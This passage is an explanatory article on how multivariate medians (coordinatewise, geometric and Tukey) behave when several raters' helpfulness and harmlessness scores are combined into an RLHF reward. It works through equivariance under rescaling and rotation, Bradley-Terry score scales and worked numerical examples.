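# How multivariate medians respond to rescaling and mixing of reward criteria

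## What does it mean to take a median of scores on several criteria?

A multivariate median is a rule for choosing a central point among several vectors, much as the ordinary median chooses a central value among numbers. Statisticians have proposed such rules since 1902, mainly to protect estimates from outliers. These rules are also relevant to training AI systems when several raters score one response on several qualities and a developer must combine all their scores into a single number.

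That number is the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes responses, a scoring system attaches a reward to each, and training makes highly rewarded responses more likely. A rater can be a person, another language model acting as a judge, or a reward model, which is a neural network that developers train to predict human preferences. A criterion is one of the qualities that a rater scores, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. With n raters and k criteria, the route from scores to reward has three steps:

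1. Rater i gives the response a score vector xᵢ = (xᵢ₁, …, xᵢₖ), with one number per criterion.
2. A rule T combines the n score vectors into one vector, T(x₁, …, xₙ).
3. Weights w₁, …, wₖ turn that vector into a reward, R = w₁T₁ + … + wₖTₖ, and the response with the higher R ranks higher.

The weighted sum in step 3 is routine. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) sets up training on several rewards with a vector of non-negative weights that add up to one. Step 2 is a different kind of problem because it combines scores over people. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) separates combining over quality dimensions from combining over people, whose preferences may conflict outright. A developer could also reverse the order, weighting each rater's scores into one number and then combining those numbers. Reversing the order can change the result with a median, though not with a mean. Only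 the order listed above calls for a median of vectors.

Suppose three raters score response A out of 10 for helpfulness and harmlessness, and their score vectors are (1, 8), (5, 2) and (9, 6). All three give a rival response (6, 4). The two weights are equal, so the reward is the sum of the combined scores, which is 10 for the rival. For response A, the mean of the three vectors is (5, 5.33), which gives a reward of 10.33. The coordinatewise median is found by taking the median of each criterion separately. The median of the helpfulness scores 1, 5 and 9 is 5, and the median of the harmlessness scores 2, 6 and 8 is 6, so the combined vector is (5, 6) and the reward is 11. Response A wins under both methods, but its margin is three times as large under the median. No rater gave the vector (5, 6), since the 5 comes from rater 2 and the 6 from rater 3.

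### Why use a median, and why there is more than one

One extreme rater can move a mean without limit. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) calls a voting rule "arbitrarily manipulable" if a single voter can bring the outcome to any chosen point, whatever the others report. The mean is such a rule, because the last rater can bring the mean of n vectors to any target t by reporting nt minus the sum of the other vectors. For example, rater 3 could give response A a mean of (10, 10) by reporting (24, 20).

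A form that accepts only scores from 0 to 10 would reject that report and limit any one rater's influence on the mean to 10/n points per criterion. Reward models usually have no such limit, and their raw outputs can be any real number. A reward model that misjudges an unusual response does the same damage as a dishonest rater.

The ordinary median resists a single extreme score. If the helpfulness score changes from 9 to 900, the mean of the three scores rises from 5 to 302, while the median stays at 5. Statisticians measure this resistance by the breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that someone must corrupt to move the estimate arbitrarily far. The breakdown point is one half for the median of a list of numbers and effectively zero for the mean, since one bad value is enough to move the mean arbitrarily far however many good ones there are.

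The median of a set of numbers can be described in three equivalent ways: the central entry of the sorted list, the point with the smallest total distance to the scores, and the point with at least half of the scores on either side, counting any score that sits on the point itself. With vectors, these descriptions no longer pick out the same point. Vectors also have no natural order for sorting, since nothing settles whether (5, 2) comes before or after (1, 8). Fischer, Mosler and colleagues (2016), in *Computing the Oja Median in R*, review the candidates and conclude that no known generalisation keeps every property of the one-dimensional median. The three medians below correspond to the three descriptions above.

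### Three definitions

The coordinatewise median, also called the marginal median, applies the ordinary median to one criterion at a time:

T_coord = (med(x₁₁, …, xₙ₁), …, med(x₁ₖ, …, xₙₖ))

With an even number of raters, the usual convention takes the midpoint of the two middle scores. The coordinatewise median is the oldest of the three; Fischer and colleagues trace it to Hayford in 1902. It is easy to compute and never compares scores on different criteria. But treating the criteria separately can produce odd results. Suppose three raters score three criteria as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Every rater praised one criterion, yet the coordinatewise median is (0, 0, 0), which no weighted average of the three reports can equal.

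The geometric median keeps the idea of smallest total distance:

T_geo = the point z that minimises ‖x₁ − z‖ + … + ‖xₙ − z‖

Here ‖v‖ = √(v₁² + … + vₖ²) is Euclidean length. Alfred Weber described the idea in 1909 as a way to choose the site for a distribution centre that minimizes the total distance to its outposts. Statisticians also call it the spatial median or, somewhat confusingly, the L₁ median. The point is unique unless all the score vectors lie on one line.

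El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe the geometric median in terms of forces. Each rater pulls the point z towards their own score vector with one unit of force, and the median is where the pulls cancel. Under a mean, the pull grows with distance, so a far-off rater can move the result a long way. But the formula for length adds the squared difference in helpfulness to the squared difference in harmlessness, which makes sense only after someone has decided how the two units compare.

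The Tukey median, which John Tukey introduced in 1975, generalises the idea of having enough scores on every side. It rests on a measure called halfspace depth. Take a point z in the plane of scores and draw a straight line through it. Count the score vectors on one side of the line, including any that lie on the line itself. Now turn the line through every angle, counting on both sides, and keep the smallest count. Divided by the number of raters, that count is the depth of z. In symbols,

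depth(z) = (1/n) · min over all directions v of #{i : v·xᵢ ≥ v·z}

where # means "the number of" and v·x is the dot product, which measures how far x lies in direction v. With more than two criteria a plane or hyperplane takes the place of the line. A point outside the cloud of scores has depth zero, because some line through it leaves every score vector on the other side.

The Tukey median is the point of greatest depth. Often a whole region ties for greatest depth, and the convention is then to take the region's centre of gravity. In one dimension, the Tukey median is the ordinary median. For the helpfulness scores 1, 5 and 9, the value 5 has two scores at or below it and two at or above it, so its depth is 2/3, the greatest of any value. The value 3 has only the score of 1 below it, so its depth is 1/3.

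### Equivariance

All of this matters because helpfulness and harmlessness are incommensurable: nothing in the scores themselves indicates how much of one is worth how much of the other. However the scales came about, somebody could have chosen different ones. The technical name for a rule that copes with such a change is equivariance. A rule T is equivariant under a transformation if transforming all the score vectors and then combining them gives the same result as combining them first and transforming afterwards. For a transformation that multiplies each vector by an invertible matrix A and adds a fixed vector b, the condition is

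T(Ax + b) = A T(x) + b

with x standing for the whole set of score vectors, every one of which undergoes the same change. The combined vector does change when the units change, but only by the conversion. Anyone who converts it back gets the answer they would have had in the old units.

Four groups of transformations matter here, in order of what they do to the criteria.

- Shifts leave A as the identity matrix and only add b. Moving from a scale of 0 to 10 to one of −5 to 5 is a shift.
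- Rescalings multiply each criterion by its own positive constant, so that A is a diagonal matrix. Scoring harmlessness out of 100 while helpfulness stays out of 10 is a rescaling.
- Rotations turn the whole cloud of scores without changing any distance in it. (Mirror images count as rotations for this purpose.) A rotation by 45 degrees replaces helpfulness and harmlessness with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. It mixes the criteria.
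- Affine maps allow any invertible A and any b.

Affine maps sound far more general than the rest, but every invertible matrix is a rotation followed by a rescaling followed by another rotation. A rule that is equivariant under shifts, rescalings and rotations is therefore equivariant under every affine map, and a rule that is not must break down under at least one of those simpler changes. For the three medians the results, stated here ahead of their proofs, are these:

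| Rule | Shifts | Rescalings | Rotations | All affine maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Coordinatewise median | yes | yes | no | no |
| Geometric median | yes | no, unless every criterion has the same factor | yes | no |
| Tukey median | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The medians' entries in the affine column match the comparison in Fischer and colleagues. *Bayesian Inference on Multivariate Medians and Quantiles* (2019) confirms that the geometric median is equivariant under shifts and rotations but not under affine maps in general. *Some results on the computing of Tukey's halfspace medain* (2016) states that the Tukey median is affine equivariant when ties are settled by averaging the deepest points.

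For a developer with separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, the rescaling column is probably the bigger concern, because changes such as moving from a 10-point scale to a 100-point one are common. Rotating the criteria is less common, though a team does this in effect whenever it redefines its criteria as blends of the old ones.

The Tukey median has advantages in the table, but its breakdown point is lower than that of the other two medians. Fischer and colleagues give one half for the coordinatewise and geometric medians and 1/(k + 1) for the Tukey median, or one third with two criteria. They also describe a fourth candidate, the Oja median, which minimises the volumes of simplices (triangles with two criteria). It too is affine equivariant, but its breakdown point falls to zero in large samples.

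### How far AI training uses medians

Published methods for training on several rewards mostly add them up, and multivariate medians appear mainly in theoretical proposals. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) observes that most studies in its field reduce several rewards to one scalar. Its list of methods includes fixed linear weights, weights that change during training, Lagrangian relaxation, Tchebycheff scalarisation and a technique from *GDPO* (2026), but no median. *GDPO* deals with unequal rewards by normalising each one separately among the responses to a prompt and then adding them.

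Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested the median in *Helping or Herding?*, a study from Google DeepMind and Google Research. They built ensembles of five reward models and combined the scores by the mean, the median, the minimum, or the mean minus the standard deviation. They used the ensembles both to pick the best of several sampled responses and as the reward in RLHF, including some training runs with the median. The ensembles generally did better than single reward models, but the choice between mean and median made little difference. For picking the best response, all the rules gave similar results, and the mean usually performed best or close to it.

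That is weak evidence for or against multivariate medians. Each reward model in the study gave one score per response, so the median was the ordinary one and there were no differences in units between criteria to handle. The five models also shared some of their mistakes, which a median cannot correct. In one experiment, the share of answers in list format rose to about half, compared with roughly 8% in the human preference data, because the reward models all gave lists higher scores.

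Since then, the median has not become a common way to combine reward models. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, list the ensemble defences in use as mean aggregation, worst-case aggregation, uncertainty penalties and weight averaging, which merges the models themselves.

Work on panels of AI judges has taken the same approach. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier research used such panels to evaluate finished models, and instead uses a panel during training. Training on a plain average of two judges' scores produced a model that scored 0.307 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, between the 0.296 and 0.338 obtained with each judge separately. Adding a filter that discarded responses on which the judges strongly disagreed raised the score to 0.347. Replacing the average with a median would have made no difference,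 because the median of two numbers is their mean. Each judge had also reduced a list of criteria to one number before the scores were combined.

Medians also serve other purposes in training. *MC-GRPO* (2026) compares each response with the median reward of the responses to the same prompt, which stabilizes learning when there are only a few responses. This median is taken over responses rather than raters. The geometric median has been used for longer in collaborative learning, where, as El-Mhamdi and colleagues recount, many participants send in model updates and some of them may be malicious. The vectors there are updates to a model's parameters rather than scores on criteria such as helpfulness.

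The proposals closest to a median of human judgements come from theory. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coordinatewise median to discourage labellers from misreporting their preferences. It fits a reward function for each labeller and takes the median of each parameter across labellers, not the median of scores. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) also fits a reward function for each person, but it does not use a median. It combines the functions with a family of rules that runs from the utilitarian sum to leximin, which puts the worst-off person first.

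## What fixes the scale of a helpfulness or harmlessness score?

Most reward models learn from comparisons. A labeller reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the more helpful one (or, in another dataset, the more harmless one), and developers then fit a network whose scores reproduce those choices. Because the labellers don't assign numbers, the size of one point depends on how they choose and how the developers train the network.

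### From choices to scores

The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response y to a prompt q a score r(q, y) and assumes that

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(q, y₁) − r(q, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The logistic function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training minimises the sum of −ln σ(gap) over all pairs, where the gap is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. Conversely, if a share p of labellers prefer y₁, the gap that fits their choices is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).

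*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that only the gap between rewards matters in the Bradley-Terry model. Adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no probability, so the choices cannot determine that constant. *Recent advances in the Bradley-Terry Model* (2026), a survey, adds that fixing one constant determines all the scores only if the comparisons connect all the items. Labellers normally compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own free constant. A trained network outputs definite numbers, but a score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another is no evidence that the first response was better. The three medians can handle a constant that all raters share, but not constants that differ from rater to rater.

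Multiplying every score by the same number, unlike adding a constant, changes the model's predictions. Doubling the scores turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 2 and raises the predicted preference rate from 73% to 88%, which would no longer match the labellers' choices. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) recalls that Bradley and Terry originally gave each item a positive strength w, and that multiplying every strength by the same number changes nothing. A reward model's score corresponds to the logarithm of w, so multiplying the strengths only adds a constant to every score.

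The choices therefore fix the scale only relative to how consistently labellers choose. Suppose a labeller perceives the difference in quality between two responses with a random error that follows a logistic distribution with spread s. The probability of choosing the better response is then σ(difference/s). *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry model from a more general one and has to set this spread to 1 to do so, which amounts to measuring quality in units of the labellers' own error. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) faces the same ambiguity in estimating a person's reward weights from choices. Multiplying both the weights and the "temperature", which represents how erratically the person chooses, by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged. The paper separates the two by requiring the weights to add up to one, which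 is a convention rather than something learned from the choices.

### What 90% and 70% agreement do to the units

Suppose that 90% of labellers agree on which response is better in a typical helpfulness pair, and 70% agree in a typical harmlessness pair. (The figures are only illustrative.) The gaps that fit these choices are

- helpfulness: ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9 = 2.20
- harmlessness: ln(0.7/0.3) = ln(7/3) = 0.85

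The helpfulness gap is 2.6 times as large as the harmlessness gap. If a developer adds the two scores with equal weights, a response that wins a typical helpfulness comparison and loses a typical harmlessness comparison would score 1.35 points higher than its competitor. If agreement were 90% on both criteria, the win and the loss would cancel.

None of this reflects how much the labellers care about harm. They judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and nobody asked them how much of one they would give up for the other. Labellers who thought harmlessness ten times as important could have made the same choices. If the lower agreement comes from an error 2.6 times as large on every harmlessness pair, all the harmlessness gaps shrink by that factor, which is strictly a rescaling.

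Agreement may be low because the responses are nearly equal, the instructions define harm vaguely, or the labellers disagree about what is harmful or are not reading closely. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models labellers whose attention scales the reward difference they act on, and who also have default habits, such as a preference for familiar formats or concise answers. The paper shows that, without further restrictions, choices alone are not enough to separate reward, attention and defaults. In the example above, inattention that cut the log-odds to 39% of their full value would turn 90% agreement into 70%. A developer looking only at the choices could not distinguish this inattention from a smaller difference in harmlessness.

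### Training time and regularisation

So far the gap has matched a known rate of agreement. But often a pair has only one label, or all its labels agree. Then no finite gap fits best, because the loss, −ln σ(gap), keeps falling as the gap grows, so something other than the labels has to limit the gap.

The scale may be fixed by when training stops. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* notes that each pair's training update is proportional to 1 − σ(gap), so it shrinks as the gap grows. This factor is 0.5 at a gap of 0, 0.1 at 2.20 and 0.01 at 4.60, but it never reaches zero. In the simplest case, where small training steps act directly on one gap, reaching 4.60 takes about ten times as many steps as reaching 2.20. Longer training can therefore double the scale without any new information about the responses.

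Regularisation, a penalty on large values, also limits the gap. With a penalty of (λ/2) × gap² on a pair with one label, the best gap is 1.63 for λ = 0.1 and 3.36 for λ = 0.01. A developer who used the weaker penalty for helpfulness and the stronger one for harmlessness would roughly double the helpfulness gaps relative to the harmlessness gaps, even if the labels were equally clear. Real networks share their parameters across many pairs, and conflicting labels on similar pairs reduce the gaps, so these figures indicate only the direction of the effect. Still, two reward models that rank responses identically can have quite different scales.

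### Scores from rules, classifiers and rating forms

Many rewards do not come from comparisons at all, and their units have other origins:

| Kind of score | Usual range | What determines the size of a point |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model fitted to choices | any real number | labellers' consistency, training time, regularisation |
| Rule, such as a check of the final answer | 0 or 1 | a convention that a pass is worth one point |
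| Classifier's probability | 0 to 1 | the distance from certain failure to certain success |
| Rating form | 1 to 5, or 1 to 10 | the number of steps on the form and how raters use them |

A shared range does not make rule-based scores comparable. *ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. Both rewards are either 0 or 1, yet few people would accept a wrong answer in exchange for a short one. The method therefore gives correctness priority when the two rewards conflict during training.

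Rewards for the same task can differ in scale too. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) compares several reward systems, from a simple check of the final answer to a model that scores the reasoning steps, and warns that their raw values are not directly comparable. It rescales each system's results so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This keeps the order within each system, but the unit depends on the lowest and highest results included in the comparison.

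The scale of a reward sometimes depends on engineering details unrelated to the quality of the answers. *Two is better than one* (2026) combines a voting reward between 0 and 1 with a measure of the model's certainty whose scale depends on the size of the model's vocabulary, the set of word pieces it can produce. A model with a vocabulary of a different size would therefore get rewards on a different scale. In image generation, *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) combines a Bradley-Terry preference reward with a checklist scored 0 or 1, and finds the weights of a plain sum extremely hard to tune because the reward that varies more can dominate.

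Probabilities raise a further problem because a developer can use them directly or convert them to log-odds, and no constant multiplier converts between the two scales. Moving from 0.50 to 0.60 adds 0.10 to the probability and 0.41 to the log-odds, while moving from 0.990 to 0.999 adds 0.009 to the probability and 2.31 to the log-odds. The choice of scale therefore determines how much small differences near certainty count in a safety classifier's score.

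The units of a rating form are also conventions. Moving from a 1-to-5 form to a 1-to-10 form, with the endpoints matched, multiplies differences by 9/4, because the first form spans four steps and the second spans nine. In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked the language model GPT-4o to rate responses from 1 to 10, separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness instructions reserve scores above 5 for responses that satisfy a list of factors such as accuracy and clarity. This gives the middle of the scale some meaning, but the two criteria still have no common unit.

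### How developers have combined the scores

Early RLHF systems included partial fixes. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, notes that shifting the reward leaves the reward model's training loss unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues therefore added a constant to the reward so that labeller-written demonstrations scored zero on average. This centred the scores without changing their spread.

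Touvron and colleagues used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety in *Llama 2* (2023). They used the safety score if they had tagged the prompt as likely to draw an unsafe response or if that score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. They then converted the selected score to log-odds and whitened it by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. They did this to keep training stable and to balance the score properly against the penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Because they whitened after selecting, they applied the same factor to both kinds of score, which could not correct a mismatch between their scales.

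Separate reward models remain common in research. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) trains one model on helpfulness pairs, one on harmlessness pairs and one on the mixture, all from the same starting network. The mixed model outputs a single number, so nobody has to choose weights, but the trade-off is hidden inside the network. Labeller agreement still affects the result. With the 90% and 70% agreement figures, the mixed model would learn to separate typical helpfulness pairs by 2.20 points and typical harmlessness pairs by 0.85.

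Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, fit Bradley-Terry reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness and combine the two objectives with weights w and 1 − w. They try a range of values for w, which is a sensible way to map the trade-offs but doesn't give w = 0.5 any special status. With reward gaps of 2.20 for a typical helpfulness pair and 0.85 for a typical harmlessness pair, the two pairs would count equally at w = 0.28.

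In their work on helpfulness and safety, Fang and colleagues use a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, and give each a weight of 1. They first calibrate the scores with fixed statistics from 512 prompts that they keep out of both training and evaluation. This makes equal weights less arbitrary than they would be on raw scores, but the weights are equal only relative to those 512 prompts and the responses to them. They report the final helpfulness and harmlessness scores separately, so they don't have to choose weights again.

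Li and colleagues do average the two. They take both models from Safe RLHF, a 2023 method that trains a language model to be helpful while keeping a measured cost at or below zero, and use minus the cost as the harmlessness score. The zero point of the cost model therefore has a meaning, unlike that of an ordinary reward model, but its unit has no set value in points of helpfulness. Their main results include the plain average of the two raw scores, and two versions of their own method come out on top:

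| Test set | Version | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 7.70 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 | 7.24 |
| HH-RLHF | p = 1 | 12.56 | 9.82 | 11.19 |
| HH-RLHF | p = 2 | 12.87 | 9.58 | 11.23 |

The parameter p controls how strongly the method rescales the training signal from each criterion. On PKU-SafeRLHF the ranking is robust to rescaling, since the p = 2 version would take the lead only if every harmlessness score shrank to about a sixth of its size. On HH-RLHF the p = 2 version leads by 0.31 points on helpfulness and trails by 0.24 on harmlessness, so multiplying the harmlessness scores by more than 1.29 puts the p = 1 version ahead. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if labeller agreement on a typical pair of responses rises from 70% to 75%, the score gap between them grows by a factor of 1.30. If all the harmlessness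 gaps grew by that factor, the HH-RLHF ranking would reverse even if the responses stayed the same.

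## When does the coordinatewise median change?

The HH-RLHF ranking is based on a plain average of raw scores, so multiplying the harmlessness scores by 1.30 would reverse it. Taking a coordinatewise median is a separate step, and rescaling only converts the median's units.

Multiplying every rater's score on one criterion by a positive number c leaves the raters in the same order, so the same rater stays in the middle and the median is multiplied by c. With an even number of raters, both middle scores are multiplied by c, and so is their midpoint. The rule handles each criterion separately, so each can have its own c. If harmlessness is scored out of 100 in the three-rater example, response A's scores of 8, 2 and 6 become 80, 20 and 60. The combined vector is then (5, 60), which converts back to (5, 6).

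Multiplying a criterion's scores by a negative c also multiplies their median by c, since reversing the order of a list leaves the same value in the middle. A developer can therefore record harm instead of harmlessness and flip the sign of the median afterwards.

### Only the order of the scores matters

With an odd number of raters, the same holds for transformations that stretch some parts of a scale more than others. Sort the scores on one criterion as x₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ x₍ₙ₎ and apply a strictly increasing function f to all of them. The transformed scores are still in order, f(x₍₁₎) ≤ … ≤ f(x₍ₙ₎), so the middle one is f of the old middle one:

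med(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)) = f(med(x₁, …, xₙ))

Each criterion can have its own f, as long as every rater's score on that criterion goes through the same f. Welk (2019) points out in *Multivariate Medians for Image and Shape Analysis* that the median depends only on the order of the data, so it works for any set with a complete order. If three raters grade harmlessness as "poor", "fair" and "good", the median is "fair", and nobody has to decide how far apart the grades are.

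The median itself is therefore the same whether we use probabilities or log-odds. Suppose three safety classifiers put the probability that a response is safe at 0.50, 0.990 and 0.999. The median is 0.990. In log-odds the three outputs are 0, 4.60 and 6.91, and the median of 4.60 converts back to 0.990. The mean does depend on the scale. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.83, while averaging the log-odds and converting back gives 0.98. With a threshold of 0.9, the developer would reject the response using the first mean and accept it using the second.

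### Midpoints and even panels

Suppose two raters give scores of 4 and 6. The midpoint is 5. Squaring the scores first gives 16 and 36, whose midpoint is 26, and the square root of 26 is about 5.10. The gap can be much larger on a strongly curved scale. If two classifiers output probabilities of 0.50 and 0.999, the midpoint is 0.75, but averaging their log-odds and converting back to a probability gives 0.97.

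Taking midpoints causes this problem with every curved transformation. The median is equivariant under f only if f sends the midpoint of any two scores to the midpoint of their transformed values. The only increasing functions that do this are straight lines, f(x) = cx + b.

One remedy is to treat every value between the two middle scores as a median. *The spatial median* (2005), a set of course notes, states that equivariance under increasing transformations then also holds for samples of even size. In the example, the interval from 4 to 6 becomes the interval from 16 to 36. But a reward has to be a single number, so an interval can't be used as one.

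The developer could instead always take the lower of the two middle scores. Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2020), in *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location*, do this for even groups by adding an imaginary participant at minus infinity in each dimension. The lower median is equivariant under every increasing transformation, but no longer under a change of sign. For harmlessness scores of 4 and 6, it is 4. If the raters score harm instead, as −4 and −6, the lower median is −6, which converts back to a harmlessness of 6, so someone has to decide which of the two scales to use.

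Midpoints also give raters a reason to exaggerate, as El-Mhamdi and colleagues mention. If there are two raters, one who believes the right score is 4 and expects the other to report 6 can report 2 to bring the midpoint to 4. A panel with an odd number of raters avoids all of these complications.

### What happens when the criteria are mixed

The coordinatewise median changes when a transformation mixes the criteria. In the three-rater example, we can replace helpfulness and harmlessness with their sum and their difference (helpfulness minus harmlessness). This is the 45-degree rotation without the division by √2, which is only a rescaling and makes no difference here.

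| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | 8 | 9 | −7 |
| Rater 2 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Rater 3 | 9 | 6 | 15 | 3 |
| Median | 5 | 6 | 9 | 3 |

A sum of 9 and a difference of 3 give a helpfulness of (9 + 3)/2 = 6 and a harmlessness of (9 − 3)/2 = 3. The combined vector is now (6, 3) instead of (5, 6), and its equal-weight total falls from 11 to 9. Every rater gives the rival a sum of 10 and a difference of 2, so it stays at (6, 4) with a total of 10 and now wins, even though both tables of scores record the same opinions.

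El-Mhamdi and colleagues use a smaller example to prove that mixing criteria can change the coordinatewise median. The vectors (0, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 1) have the coordinatewise median (1, 1), but rotating them by 45 degrees, taking the median and rotating back gives (1.5, 1.5). Here the sum of the coordinates rises from 2 to 3, so mixing doesn't change rewards in a consistent direction.

The coordinatewise median changes because mixing the criteria changes the distance it minimises. It minimises the total ℓ₁ distance to the raters' score vectors. For a rater whose scores differ from a given point by a in helpfulness and b in harmlessness, this distance is |a| + |b|. In the new criteria, it is |a + b| + |a − b|, which equals twice the larger of |a| and |b|. The rule therefore now minimises the total of each rater's larger gap. In the example, the summed gaps total 14 for (5, 6) and 18 for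 (6, 3), but the larger gaps total 12 for (5, 6) and 9 for (6, 3).

Much smaller rotations can also reverse the ranking. With helpfulness on the horizontal axis, rotating both axes anticlockwise by an angle θ gives response A a total of 11 − 4 sin 2θ, for angles up to about 34 degrees. The total drops below 10, reversing the ranking, once θ passes 7.2 degrees. Over a quarter turn, after which the axes repeat, the total ranges from 7.3 to 12.9, and the rival wins for nearly half of the angles.

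### Are helpfulness and harmlessness privileged axes?

A defender of the coordinatewise median can reply that nobody would use the rotated criteria. The sum is a reasonable measure of overall quality, but the difference rises when a response becomes either more helpful or more harmful, and no developer would ask raters to score that. Raters have instructions for helpfulness and harmlessness and can explain a score on either. The medians are also easy to interpret. Response A's median harmlessness of 6 means that at least half of the raters scored it 6 or higher and at least half scored it 6 or lower. On this view, helpfulness and harmlessness are privileged axes, and behaviour under rotation does not matter.

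The reply works against the difference, but not against mixing in general. Suppose new instructions make each point of harmlessness add half a point to helpfulness. Response A's helpfulness scores become 5, 6 and 12, with a median of 6, and its median harmlessness is still 6. Subtracting the 3 points of credit for harmlessness leaves a helpfulness of 3 and a total of 9, so the rival wins again. The same happens with any credit between 0.25 and 1.5 points per point of harmlessness. Such instructions are easy to imagine, because many people would say that a dangerous answer isn't helpful. The two criteria may well overlap like this already, but nobody has measured how much.

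Research on voting offers another possible argument for fixed axes. In the facility location problem, each participant reports a preferred place, a rule picks one site, and everyone wants it as close as possible. A rule is strategyproof if no participant can bring the site closer by lying. Jia (2026), in *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces*, assumes that participants care only about Euclidean distance, which favours no axes at all, and asks which strategyproof rules also meet four other conditions:

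- The rule ignores who made which report.
- It follows a unanimous group.
- Its result shifts along with the reports when they all shift together.
- No single participant can move the result arbitrarily far.

Jia proves that every such rule uses one fixed set of perpendicular axes. Along each axis, the rule picks the report at a fixed rank, such as the second lowest, but never the lowest or highest. With three participants, that rank must be the median.

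Requiring honest reporting therefore leads to fixed axes, but the theorem does not determine which ones. Under Jia's assumptions, the medians of sums and differences are just as strategyproof as the medians of helpfulness and harmlessness. The assumptions fit human raters, who may want the combined vector to be close to their own, better than reward models, which have no stake in the outcome. Using Euclidean distance also presupposes that the two scales are comparable.

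Jia contrasts this with older theorems, in which people who agree on the ideal point can still care to different degrees about each dimension. In those theorems, the axes are part of the preferences from the start. This is a stronger reason to use helpfulness and harmlessness as the axes, provided that raters' views separate along those lines, so that the level of harmlessness a rater wants doesn't depend on how helpful the response is. A rater who accepts some risk in a useful answer to a medical question, but none in a useless one, doesn't meet this condition.

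Some researchers treat the axes as a design choice. Goel and Hann-Caruthers cite work by Gershkov and colleagues in which a well-chosen rotation before taking the medians can bring the outcome closer to what participants want, as measured by least squares. Grübel (1996), in *Orthogonalization of multivariate location estimators*, avoids the choice by averaging the coordinatewise median over all rotations. In other applications, the axes have no meaning that would justify using them. *Internal Flow Signatures for Self-Checking and Refinement in LLMs* (2026) centres vectors from inside a language model with a coordinatewise median because it resists outliers, but acknowledges that this median, unlike the geometric median, is not rotation-equivariant.

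A poor choice of axes can increase the total Euclidean distance from the median to the reports only by a limited amount. For three participants in two dimensions, Goel and Hann-Caruthers prove that this total is at most √5/2, or about 1.12, times the smallest possible total for the coordinatewise median. The bound covers every rotation because rotating the axes doesn't change Euclidean distances. In the three-rater example, the smallest possible total is 12.05, compared with 12.47 for (5, 6) and 12.73 for (6, 3). Both vectors are within 6% of the minimum but lead to different winners, so the choice of axes can decide a close ranking even when the median is nearly optimal by this measure.

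The criteria that raters scored seem the best default, since those are the questions they answered. That is a reason to write the questions carefully, because another sensible set might have produced a different ranking.

### Splitting and merging criteria

Developers are more likely to split a criterion than to rotate two of them. Suppose the harmlessness score is the average of two parts, one for avoiding dangerous instructions and one for avoiding abusive language. The three raters might have reached their harmlessness scores for response A like this:

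| | Dangerous instructions | Abusive language | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Rater 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rater 3 | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Median | 6 | 2 | 6 |

Response A's harmlessness score is 6 if the raters average the two parts before the developer takes the median. If the developer takes the median of each part and then averages the medians, the score is (6 + 2)/2 = 4. This lowers Response A's total from 11 to 9, so the rival, which every rater gave 4 on both parts, wins with 10.

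The gap arises because the raters fall in a different order on each part. Rater 1 is in the middle on dangerous instructions and at the top on abusive language, so the two medians come from different raters. If the order were the same on both parts, one rater would be in the middle on both, and splitting would change nothing. Splitting is therefore fairly safe when some raters are simply stricter than others, and riskier when they disagree about which kind of harm is present.

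Splitting harmlessness into several criteria does not affect the combined helpfulness score, because the coordinatewise median takes the median of each criterion separately. For the same reason, entering the same criterion twice at half the weight does not change the result. A developer can also do the reverse and merge criteria. In the extreme case, merging them all into one overall score gives response A the median of the raters' totals, which is 9.

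### When the result lies outside the range of opinion

The convex hull of the score vectors is the set of all their weighted averages, with non-negative weights that add up to one. For three raters and two criteria, it is a triangle with the raters' score vectors at its corners. A combined vector inside the hull is a compromise between the raters, but no weighted average of their scores can produce a vector outside it.

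With two criteria and an odd panel, the coordinatewise median m always lies inside the hull. To prove it, suppose that m were outside. Some straight line would then have m on one side and every rater on the other, so there would be numbers v₁ and v₂ with

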